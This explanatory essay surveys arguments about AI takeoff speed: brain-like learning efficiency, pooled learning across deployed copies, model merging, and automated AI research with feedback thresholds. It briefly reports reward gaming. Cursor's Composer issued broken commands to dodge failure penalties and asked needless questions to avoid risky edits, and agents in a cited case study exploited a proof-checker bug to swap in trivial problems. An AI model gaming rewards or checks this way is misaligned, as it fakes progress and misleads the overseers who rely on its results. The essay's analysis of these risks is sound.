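A reader of his essay suggested that researchers had only recently become able to afford the right experiments. In 2025, a training run with as much computation as a human lifetime cost roughly $200,000, and the reader expected the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years. This explanation works less well for Byrnes's own figure of 2 × 10^22 operations, which would have cost about $13,000 at the 2025 price, an amount many university departments could have paid.

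Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, argues that a sudden large gain in software efficiency is unlikely. Cannell, whose background is in deep learning and graphics programming, notes that game programmers have usually needed only a few years to get nearly everything out of each new generation of hardware, and that even a clever programmer could not run a modern game engine on an Atari console. He also notes that evolution has experimented with brains for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar designs in distant lineages, and that AI researchers have since rediscovered the same basic solution, neural networks.

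This argument is mainly about designs better than the brain, but Byrnes's argument requires only one as good as the brain. Cannell and Byrnes disagree about whether deep learning has already caught up with the brain. Cannell estimates that matching a human lifetime of learning would take 10^24 to 10^26 operations on current chips, a range that includes GPT-4's training. Byrnes's estimate is 50 to 5,000 times lower. If Cannell is right, the brain has no undiscovered method that would let developers match its learning with far less computation.

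One of Byrnes's readers offered some evidence for Cannell's side. Most language models use a design called the transformer, and several newer designs, such as Mamba, match it but don't clearly beat it, so perhaps there is no much better design nearby. Another reader answered that these designs might all share the same limitation. Nobody can settle this until someone can say what the cortex computes.

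### Would early versions be weak and visible?

New technologies usually work badly before they work well. A reader who had worked for years in a lab that modelled the cortex hoped that brain-like AI would do the same, so that people could watch it improve and take the danger seriously. Byrnes replied that brain-like AI is already at the stage of working badly. He said researchers have worked on brain-like algorithms for decades, and hardly anyone notices because other AI does everything better. He thought a brain-like system would attract attention only when it did something useful that language models could not, and that by then it would be nearly finished.

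His reply becomes more plausible as language models improve, because a new algorithm has to meet a higher standard to compete with them. But better language models also make the jump from existing AI to the new algorithm smaller. If language models already did most research and office work, an algorithm that overtook them would arrive in a world that had changed a lot and already had powerful AI.

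Greenblatt made the most detailed case against Byrnes in comments under *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects the first useful version of such an algorithm to be inefficient and to run on an enormous cluster. He thinks somebody would use far more hardware to train a system that automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also argues that a simple core would not make the algorithm quick to develop, because language models took many years to develop even though he thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how they work.

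Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new algorithm with imitation of human text, which would give them useful but imperfect systems earlier. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with learning. He argues that if Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she learns more by asking what he means than by repeating it. Greenblatt answered that people do learn from one another's behaviour, and that developers only need some way to use human data. Greenblatt's argument is more convincing, since companies would have a strong incentive to look for one.

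Another reader argued that because evolution improves animals by small steps, each of which has to be useful, the brain's algorithm may consist of perhaps 20 separate innovations. A system with only some of them might be very expensive to run or only as capable as an unskilled person. A third reader replied that engineers need not follow evolution's order. Someone who copied a modern steam engine part by part might have a machine that did nothing until the last part was in place, even though its inventors had developed it from cruder engines that all worked. So evolution's route is weak evidence about what developers will see along the way.

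Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero allows a rough calculation. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled Go player, two standard deviations above the median, to strongly superhuman play, at 7.5, would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI in general he expects slower progress near the top of the human range, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. Covering the same 5.5 standard deviations would then take

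10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000 times as much computation

Starting from Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 operations, that comes to about 8 × 10^26 operations. That much computation would be too expensive for a group in a basement but affordable for the largest companies. So even on Greenblatt's assumption, an algorithm as efficient as the one Byrnes imagines could produce a fast takeoff at a big company.

Checking the results of learning also takes resources. A reader doubted that a system could reach human level in secret and with few resources, because it would have to test what it had learned, and outsiders might notice the resources it used. Byrnes agrees that an AI cannot know what it has had no way to find out. He imagines a superintelligence running hundreds of thousands of laboratory experiments at once, which would be hard to hide. A computer can check results in programming and mathematics, so a system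 could become excellent at both in a basement. It could not become excellent at medicine or sales until it had access to patients and customers. Byrnes's estimate of at most two years for takeoff is therefore better suited to a learning-based definition of superintelligence than to a capability-based one.

Greenblatt thinks takeoff is more likely to last between six months and a few years, with some chance of about a decade. He gives roughly 3% to the basement scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He gives about 10% to a smaller sudden advance, worth at least two years of normal progress, before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% to one before extreme superintelligence.

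Part of his reason is that companies have invested huge sums in AI. People who expected a slow takeoff predicted this and people who expected a sudden one did not, so he counts the investment as evidence of about two to one for a slow takeoff. Someone who had put 50% on a sudden takeoff would go down to 33%, but someone who had put 90% on it would still be at 82%.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

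Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated much the same question in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, the general design of a mind, so a small team with a few deep insights could pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought it depended mostly on content, meaning a vast number of facts, skills and methods that many people accumulate. He expected progress to be gradual and spread across many organisations, because no team could invent all of that content alone.

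Hanson sympathised with Douglas Lenat, whose Cyc project paid people to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat believed AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. The mechanic who needs only two tests because he knows the usual faults illustrates this.

Language models give some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Cyc never led to general intelligence, while models built on a design that fits in a short paper learned law, chemistry and programming from the same kind of training, as Yudkowsky might have hoped. But those models got their abilities from enormous amounts of human writing, and several companies reached similar levels within months of one another, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

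AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman play without learning from human games, which seems to support Yudkowsky. Cannell objects that AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than any person could in a lifetime, so it did not learn more from each game than people do. Go is also so simple that a small network can model it completely. AlphaZero could generate its own training data because its programmers had given it the rules.

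Hanson's objection to a sudden takeoff is weaker now than in 2008. Back then, somebody would have had to collect and organise the content for a new architecture. Today, a new architecture could start with the existing stockpile of written knowledge, and would mainly lack what people have never written down.

### Did people leap ahead through better brains or through culture?

People are far more capable than chimpanzees, although the two lineages separated only about six million years ago. This difference would be a precedent for the takeoff Byrnes describes if a better learning algorithm caused it, but a much weaker one if culture did, because AI systems already learn from human culture.

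Cannell gives most of the credit to culture. He describes the human brain as a standard primate brain, somewhat larger and trained for longer, with childhood perhaps twice as long. The change came from language, which let people pass on what they had learned, while other animals' knowledge mostly dies with them. He thinks this can happen only once, because there is no second step from being unable to share ideas to being able to.

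A simple model shows how much passing on knowledge can matter. Suppose each generation adds an amount *a* of new knowledge and keeps a share *r* of what its parents knew. Total knowledge then settles at

knowledge = *a* / (1 − *r*)

With *r* at 0.5, that is 2*a*. Doubling everyone's speed of discovery would raise it to 4*a*. Raising *r* to 0.99 instead would bring it to 100*a*. So a modest change in how well people teach one another can look, from outside, like an enormous improvement in their brains.

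The AI researcher Quintin Pope made a related argument in 2023. Evolution changes the genome about once a generation, while a brain learns continuously. If a brain updated itself only once a second, it would make nearly 800 million updates in 25 years. Almost all of that learning was lost at death until culture let people pass more of it on. AI training never had this loss, because developers keep the trained parameters, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same sudden leap.

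Byrnes replied that language models still could not learn without new data, as mathematicians would if they were locked in a building for a month with pens and paper and came out knowing more mathematics. He thought takeoff could be fast if somebody got this kind of learning to work reliably in language models. A reader answered that takeoff would be sudden only if the first version to work at all worked extremely well. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has since given models something similar in mathematics. Their scores on FrontierMath rose quickly, but this took many rounds of improvement and a great deal of computing power.

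Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised in human homes did not learn to talk or do arithmetic as children do. Byrnes also mentions Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without having grown up with a grammatical language, so their brains supplied something their culture had not. A language model trained without any grammatical text would not invent its own grammar.

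One reader of Cannell's essay objected that his arguments would also have ruled out the leap from chimpanzees to humans, since a chimpanzee might have thought its own brain was close to the limit. Another asked why software couldn't improve further on whatever made Einstein more capable than an average person, given that their brains used about the same amount of computation. Cannell replied that human ability seems to level off, since about 100 billion people have lived and none was ten times as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann.

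The absence of anyone far beyond von Neumann is weak evidence of a ceiling on ability. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of a million people is about 4.8 standard deviations above average, and the best of 100 billion is only about 6.7. Even a very large population would therefore contain nobody far beyond von Neumann, even if such a mind were possible. Most people who have ever lived also never had a chance to learn mathematics.

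People have had brains of about modern size for some 300,000 years but began farming only about 12,000 years ago, so the algorithm alone did not make them powerful quickly. These dates are consistent with human power depending on both brains and culture. A brain-like AI would not have to wait that long, because it could begin by reading what people have since discovered.

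## Could AI become superintelligent by learning many jobs at once?

In his June 2025 essay, Patel imagined a company deploying copies of one AI model throughout the economy. Each copy learns its job by doing it. The copies might share what they learn much faster than people, who have to talk, write and teach. The company merges the lessons into one model, which in effect learns every job in the world. Patel called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He thought it could make the model superintelligent in practice quite quickly, even if nobody improved its learning algorithm any further.

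When Patel put the idea to Sutskever that November, he contrasted it with recursive self-improvement. A very efficient learner might become good at AI research and improve itself. But even if it never did, its copies could learn every job at the same time and combine their knowledge, whereas people cannot merge their minds.

Suppose a new employee needs six months to become useful. One person learning 1,000 jobs in a row would need 500 years, while 1,000 copies of an AI, each learning one job no faster than a person, would need six months. Merging what they learned into one model would give it a far wider range than any person, but in each job it would only match a colleague with six months' experience. To greatly exceed experienced professionals, it would need many copies in each job, or much more time.

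### Learning on the job, with permission

Most current products keep new lessons in context or notes, but a few companies already retrain a shared model on what its users do. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model to predict a programmer's next edit, based on which suggestions users accept or reject. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor reports that one new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

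*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's parameters and tests the result. It can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison test on real users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

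These are the company's own figures, and the gains are small for so much data. Composer also learns only one kind of work, using rewards that engineers designed.

Composer also learned bad habits. The training process threw away examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid the penalty for failing. It also asked unnecessary questions to avoid making risky edits. Cursor found and corrected both problems. In a model that combined what it learned from jobs across the whole economy, a habit like this could spread from one job to all the others within hours.

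The developer would also need permission to use what the copies learned. A copy working for a drug company would learn which compounds had failed, and that company would not want its competitors to benefit. Law firms and hospitals have a duty of confidentiality. If customers like these refused, the shared model would miss the lessons that are hardest to get elsewhere.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says that sharing experience between real users should require consent and safeguards against leaks. Its system shares methods for doing a task but keeps each user's preferences separate. That would protect many private details, but not the drug company's secret, which is the lesson the AI would share.

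### What happens when agents pool experience?

Hu and colleagues tested their system on recorded website tasks with four language models. Sharing raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, compared with agents that could use only their own user's history. For one model, the gain fell from 4.10 points when the user had no experience of the website to 1.30 points when the history covered about half of the relevant websites, and to zero when it covered nearly all of them.

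The results also contain some evidence of transfer. Agents whose only experience was with other websites scored 6 to 8 points higher than agents with no memory. But using one website is a lot like using another, so this is weak evidence that lessons from accounting would help with nursing.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives a reason to expect limited transfer, although he uses it to argue that current AI is less useful than it seems. He describes a biologist who checks whether dots on slides are macrophages, a type of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do this, but the training would have to suit how her laboratory prepares slides. If much of what people learn at work is this specific, merging lessons from a thousand laboratories will help less in the next one. The merged model would still have to learn that laboratory's methods, though it might do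 so faster.

Sharing more can also do harm. When Hu and colleagues let agents see other users' preferences, one model scored 50.05 on a programming test, compared with 57.63 when it saw only its own user's preferences. Some agents followed another user's preferences even though those preferences were labelled and the agents had instructions not to follow them.

A larger memory does not always help an agent. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) had agents write short lessons after each task, then merged the lessons into guidelines. A strong model kept improving as the researchers added guidelines, but another model completed 51.2% of its tasks with all 199 guidelines and 55.4% with a selection of about 29.

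The clearest success comes from robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 identical robots practised the same task and sent their attempts to a shared model. When a robot failed, the system searched other robots' successful attempts for similar moments and trained the model more heavily on those moments. People marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene, but gave no further demonstrations.

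The success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots. It reached 86.7% with 16 robots and fell below the starting rate with eight. The method of choosing examples also mattered. When 16 robots learned from all the successes equally, the success rate was only 64.2%, lower than before the robots pooled their data. The final tests used two robots that had contributed no data, so the skill transferred between machines. However, each task had a separately trained model, so the experiment shows many robots learning one job rather than many jobs.

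### Merging what the copies have learned

If each copy learns by changing its own parameters, the simplest way to merge the copies is to average their parameters, but this can damage what each copy learned. The two-parameter model used earlier to explain forgetting provides an example. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and both parameters start at 1. One copy learns that the input (1, 0) should give 3, so its parameters become (3, 1). Another learns that (1, 1) should give 8, so its parameters become (4, 4).

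| Method | Parameters | Answer to (1, 0), should be 3 | Answer to (1, 1), should be 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the copies | (3.5, 2.5) | 3.5 | 6 |
| Add both changes | (6, 4) | 6 | 10 |
| Train one model on both tasks | (3, 5) | 3 | 8 |

Large models have many more parameters, so their lessons need not collide as badly. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained nine specialists from the same starting model, in subjects including algebra, chemistry and programming. They then tested 10,866 merged models of various sizes. The average loss followed

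loss = floor + *A* / (*k* + *b*)

where *k* is the number of specialists in the merger, and *A* and *b* are constants for a given model size. Each specialist's change contains something useful to the others and something peculiar to itself. Averaging cancels out more of the peculiarities as *k* grows, but it cannot push the loss below the floor. Five specialists gave 85% of the improvement available from all nine, and six gave 90%.

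Merging specialists performed nearly as well as training one model on all the subjects, and it used very little computation. Larger models also reached a lower minimum loss. But test scores stopped improving after fewer specialists than the loss did, at about three for the Llama models. The results are averaged over different combinations of specialists, so they do not directly show how much of its algebra skill the algebra specialist loses in a merger.

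A developer could avoid averaging by collecting the copies' experience and training one model on all of it. Patel credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with a version of this idea, in which specialised agents do their jobs and then pass what they have learned to a "hive mind" model, which absorbs it in batches. This approach corresponds to the last row of the table. It would probably need a lot more computation than averaging, and customers would have to let the developer keep records of their work.

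### How much would a thousand copies help?

Patel himself expects diminishing returns. In his December 2025 essay, he wrote that the first 1,000 copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, and the next 1,000 would learn less. He doubted that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suspected that improvement might follow a power law in the number of copies, but gave no exponent.

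If the exponent is −0.3, then

error = *c* × *N*^(−0.3)

where *N* is the number of copies and *c* is the error rate of a single copy. The exponent is an assumption, though it is close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for training data. A thousand times as many copies would cut the error by a factor of 1,000^0.3, or about eight. Doubling the number of copies cuts it by 19%, and halving the error takes about ten times as many copies.

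The table assumes that a single copy gets 40% of its tasks wrong. The last column adds a floor of 4 percentage points for mistakes that pooling can't remove.

| Copies | Error without a floor | Error with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 20% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 8.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The robots improved faster than this. When their number rose from 16 to 96, failures at packing phones fell from 16 in 120 trials to 2, so six times as many robots cut failures eightfold. But two failures are too few to estimate the improvement precisely, and a task with one box and a fixed set of objects has far fewer surprises than most jobs.

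Even with diminishing returns in reducing error, a model can become much more useful. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. With an error rate of 1% per step, a model finishes 37% of jobs correctly. Cutting the error rate to an eighth of that raises the share to 88%.

If improvement depends on the total experience of all the copies, a fixed number of them would improve quickly and then slow down. The error would halve between day 1 and day 10, again by day 100, and again by day 1,000. To keep a steady pace, the developer would have to keep deploying more copies. If the number doubled every six months, the error would halve about every 20 months.

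So if each copy learned only as fast as a person, the merged model could gain a very wide range of skills within months, but it would probably need years to become much better than professionals in each field. In Bostrom's terms, that is a moderate takeoff. Faster learning would shorten the takeoff, except in work where results take a long time to appear. For example, a million copies treating cancer patients would still need five years to measure five-year survival.

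### Sutskever on growth and gradual release

When Patel asked whether broad deployment would cause an intelligence explosion, Sutskever talked mainly about the economy. He thought it could grow very rapidly for some time, because companies would have strong reasons to use AI that learned quickly, unless regulation stopped them. But he called the rate hard to predict because, although the AI workers would be very efficient, the world is big and its parts move at different speeds. For example, an AI system might learn to design a factory in a week, then wait two years for a permit. Sutskever also expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster.

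His own company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), originally planned instead to take a "straight shot" at superintelligence without selling weaker systems first, to avoid the compromises that come with market competition. In the interview he said SSI might change this plan, either because the work could take a long time or because it is valuable for people to see powerful AI in use. Even under the original plan, he would release the system gradually.

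Over the previous year, he had come to think it more important to release AI gradually and in advance, because people, including most who work on AI, find it very hard to imagine future systems. He thought reading an essay about a powerful system was nothing like watching one work. He predicted that once AI felt powerful, rival companies would cooperate more on safety, governments and the public would want to act, and developers would become much more cautious.

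Patel added that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. The comparison is weaker for a system that learns during use, since an aeroplane's design stays the same between flights. Gradual release would give people time to notice problems only if the developer also limited how quickly the model could change.

SSI's plans remained unclear in 2026. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reported in July that a deal with Nvidia would increase SSI's computing capacity tenfold. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that an investor expected SSI's first model within days. It also reported speculation that the model could update its parameters while reading a document, but Sutskever had not commented.

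### Would one company pull ahead?

A takeoff through broad deployment would be much easier to notice than one inside a laboratory. Employers would see their AI workers improve from month to month, and competitors would see the developer's sales grow. Employers would also have some power over the takeoff, because the model could not learn nursing or sales without access to their patients and buyers. But that power would shrink as they came to depend on the model. Each employer would also see only its own part of the work, so only the developer would know how much the merged model could do.

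Sutskever expected several such systems to appear at roughly the same time, 5 to 20 years after the interview. Patel objected that if one company built a human-level learner first, it could put a copy into every job and collect all the gains. Sutskever replied that competitors would produce something similar after a while, and each would then specialise. One might become excellent at litigation, for example, through so much computation and experience that rivals would not want to start from the beginning.

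Patel pointed out that this seems to contradict the premise, since a system that can learn any job doesn't need to specialise. Sutskever called the argument valid but had a strong intuition that things would not go that way. His intuition does little to answer the objection, and the investment he describes could just as easily protect a single leader that had entered every field first.

A week later, Patel gave better reasons for doubting his own objection. He expected continual learning to arrive in stages, with human-level ability taking another 5 to 10 years after the first versions. He thought competitors would figure out how each version worked and copy it. He also noted that earlier advantages of this kind, such as having more users, had not stopped the three leading companies from overtaking one another every month or so.

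The power law suggests that, with an exponent of −0.3, a company with ten times as many copies as its rival would make about half as many errors. In some markets customers would accept the weaker system at a lower price, but a hospital might always choose the one with half the errors, which would give the leader more patients to learn from. Rivals could copy the leader's algorithm, but not what its system had learned inside its customers' offices and hospitals, unless those customers gave them access too.

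## Can systems that learn inefficiently automate AI research?

Byrnes's sudden jump and Patel's broad deployment both begin with an AI system that learns about as well as a person. A third account of takeoff begins with models like today's, which need enormous amounts of data. A company trains them at great cost until they can do AI research, then runs many copies to look for a more efficient learning algorithm.

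### Training for one job

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, divides this route into three phases in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). First, companies scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. The automated researchers then improve AI software very quickly inside a data centre. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion because it relies on better software rather than more chips. Finally, the improved AI learns thousands of jobs across the economy.

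The second phase starts when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Forethought guesses that the two together might then make ten times as much progress as the researchers alone, because each is strong where the other is weak.

In his December 2025 essay, Patel was puzzled that some people both expected human-level AI soon and supported the huge investment in reinforcement learning. If a human-like learner is close, he wrote, training models on outcomes that a computer can check is "doomed". One answer, from the capability-first route, is that expensive training doesn't have to stay useful for long if it produces the automated researchers who find the better learner. The company can also spread the cost over many copies of the model.

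A system that lacks a kind of learning may still be able to invent it, just as engineers who could not have beaten Kasparov built Deep Blue, which did. The more serious worry is that research consists largely of learning from experiments, so a system that learns badly may also be bad at looking for a better algorithm.

### Why AI research may suit machines

A company that wants to automate nursing needs access to hospitals, but an AI company already does AI research itself. If its models do a research task badly, its staff can study what went wrong and build tasks for the models to practice on.

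Many of the experiments are also quick and easy to score, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. For example, a researcher can change a few lines of a training program, train a small model overnight and see whether its loss has fallen. *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, points to AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes candidate programs and a search keeps improving them. AlphaEvolve has found faster ways to multiply matrices.

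According to the same paper, most gains in algorithmic efficiency have come from many small changes that add up, rather than from a few breakthroughs. This makes automated research look more feasible, because automated researchers could try thousands of small changes without much insight.

Artificial researchers would also be easy to multiply. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people takes decades. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after 15 months. The paper says this would be at the same cost, but notes that the growth rate includes extra spending on hardware. If the cost of running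 a fixed amount of AI work falls fourfold a year, as the paper also estimates, running 18 times as many for the same money would become possible after about two years.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he now believed AI research would be automated end to end, which he called a "reluctant view". The Decoder reported that he put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028.

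### What could hold automated researchers back

Choosing what to work on is harder to practise than programming. Forethought notes that there is plenty of data on code but much less showing good research taste. If reinforcement learning continues to transfer poorly between skills, companies may have to build practice tasks for most parts of a researcher's job.

AI that learns inefficiently could also fall behind people at using techniques it has just invented, even if it matches them at using older ones. Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs about it. When AI invents something equally important, no such material will exist yet. A human researcher could read one paper and start using the idea, but a model that learns inefficiently might need a huge number of examples, which other models would have to write. Forethought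 calls this the "paradigm tax".

*From AGI to ASI* raises a related doubt about whether models can form new concepts. It calls it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's, but only on science from before Newton, would reason its way to general relativity. That is a very high standard, since no single person got from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity either. A better learning algorithm might need only a new combination of known ideas. But if small changes run out before anyone reaches human-level sample efficiency, automated researchers will need a kind of conceptual insight that nobody has yet shown they have.

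Computing power also limits automated researchers. Suppose an experiment takes four days to plan and program and six to run. Researchers that planned and programmed instantly would still have to wait six days, so the work would go only 1.7 times as fast. To go faster, they would have to choose better experiments or learn more from smaller ones, which makes judgement more valuable as thinking takes less time.

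Easily scored experiments carry the risk that systems will learn to raise the score without improving anything. *From AGI to ASI* describes a case study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. In AI research, a false improvement could go into the next model, which would then help evaluate the one after it.

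### When does progress speed up?

Even if AI can do all the research, progress may still slow down, because improvements get harder to find. Forethought's researchers express the balance with a number called *r*. If doubling the total research effort so far doubles the quality of the software *r* times, then

software quality = (cumulative research effort)^*r*

Software quality here means how much a company can get from a fixed amount of computing power. To double it, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. Once AI does the research, the effort available per month is proportional to software quality, so it is twice as large after each doubling. The time each doubling takes, compared with the previous one, is therefore

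time ratio = 2^(1/*r*) / 2

Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort as the last but gets twice as much per month, so it takes 0.89 times as long. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much effort and takes 1.19 times as long.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold.

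| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.59 times as long | 32 years | 86 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2 months | 3.1 years |

With *r* at 1.2, the formula gives infinitely good software after about four and a half years. Progress would have to level off before then, so the formula can only describe the early part of an explosion.

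Bostrom's formula gives the same results if research effort counts as what he calls optimization power. Constant recalcitrance corresponds to an *r* of 1, and Benthall's case of linear growth to an *r* of 0.5.

### What are the estimates of *r*?

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are very wide and extend below it. The data on research inputs and outputs are also poor. For instance, if a company doubles its research staff and its experimental computing power in the same year, researchers can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. Forethought adds that a large part of the measured efficiency gains may have come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

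Some new algorithms also work well only in models trained with a lot of computing power and data. Forethought says the estimate of *r* should be halved if algorithmic progress would have been half as fast without the growth in training computation. An *r* of 1.2 would become 0.6, and the ten doublings would take 86 years instead of three. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion.

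Forethought is less worried about data. Above human level, AI would have to create better training examples than people can supply, and this would be slower than collecting human work. But even if every step of progress takes 50% longer, each can still be shorter than the last. For example, steps of 12, 9 and 7 months would become 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

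This argument depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes only 11% less time than the last, so a handicap that grew by more than about 12% per doubling would cancel the acceleration. The paradigm tax could grow that fast at first, as new techniques moved further from anything people had written about. It would shrink if the automated researchers used some of their effort to improve how models learn.

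*r* also doesn't determine how fast the explosion starts. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, three years of progress is a factor of 1,000, or ten doublings. If *r* is 1.2, the first doubling would have to take less than two months for all ten to fit within a year.

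That would be much faster than recent software progress. *From AGI to ASI* uses a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, or a doubling every seven or eight months, though it also cites an estimate of sixfold. At the threefold rate, automation would have to make software research about four times as fast from the start and then keep accelerating it.

### Is the feedback strong enough today?

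Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure the feedback with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Their basic model has two loops. Better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with research. Progress accelerates without any extra people or chips when

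effect of algorithms on finding new ones + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1

Suppose the first effect is 0.3. If 1% better algorithms raise capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability speeds up research by 1.2%, the total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.9 and progress slows down. If the 1.2% rises to 1.6%, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Replacing every human researcher with AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for this acceleration. The total can also fall back below 1 if researchers run short of computing power or data, so progress could accelerate for a while and then slow down.

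To apply the model, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, that would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with the required 4 times.

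The estimate relies on how much AI reportedly speeds up engineers, which may be a poor guide to research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that both the data and the model are highly uncertain. But they find ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. This number measures the strength of the feedback relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next.

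It would be hard to tell at the time whether AI had passed the threshold. With a reproduction number of 0.95, a 1% improvement leads to another of 0.95% in the next cycle, then about 0.90%, and the gains add up to 4.5% after five cycles. With a reproduction number of 1.05, they add up to 5.5%, and other causes of progress could easily make that difference hard to detect. After 50 cycles, the totals would be about 18% and 209%. AI could pass the threshold before anyone saw progress accelerate, and progress could also be fast below the threshold, for example because companies were buying more chips.

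### How much AI research do models do?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings for this measure, called the R&D Automation Index, so an error in how Claude judges research could affect the result.

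Anthropic has also found no sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress, which is compatible with the 26% figure. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that work instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, but experiments still take time to run.

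OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. The claim relies on OpenAI's own measurements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

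As an independent check, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that the share of engineering a model can do overstates how much of the research it can do.

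### Taking away the instructions

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that separates following a method from working one out. It has 60 research projects in 11 sciences, from astronomy to robotics. In one project, the system receives measurements of something that changes across space and time and has to predict how it will develop.

Each project comes in four versions with the same data and scoring. The first explains the whole method step by step, including the equations. The second gives only the general type of method. The third gives just the goal and the data, and the fourth adds irrelevant information.

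| Help given | Average of 18 systems | GPT-5.6 Sol, "ultra" setting | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 50.91 | 71.78 | 72.29 |
| Type of method only | 29.10 | 49.57 | 45.80 |
| Goal and data only | 26.62 | 51.60 | 40.70 |
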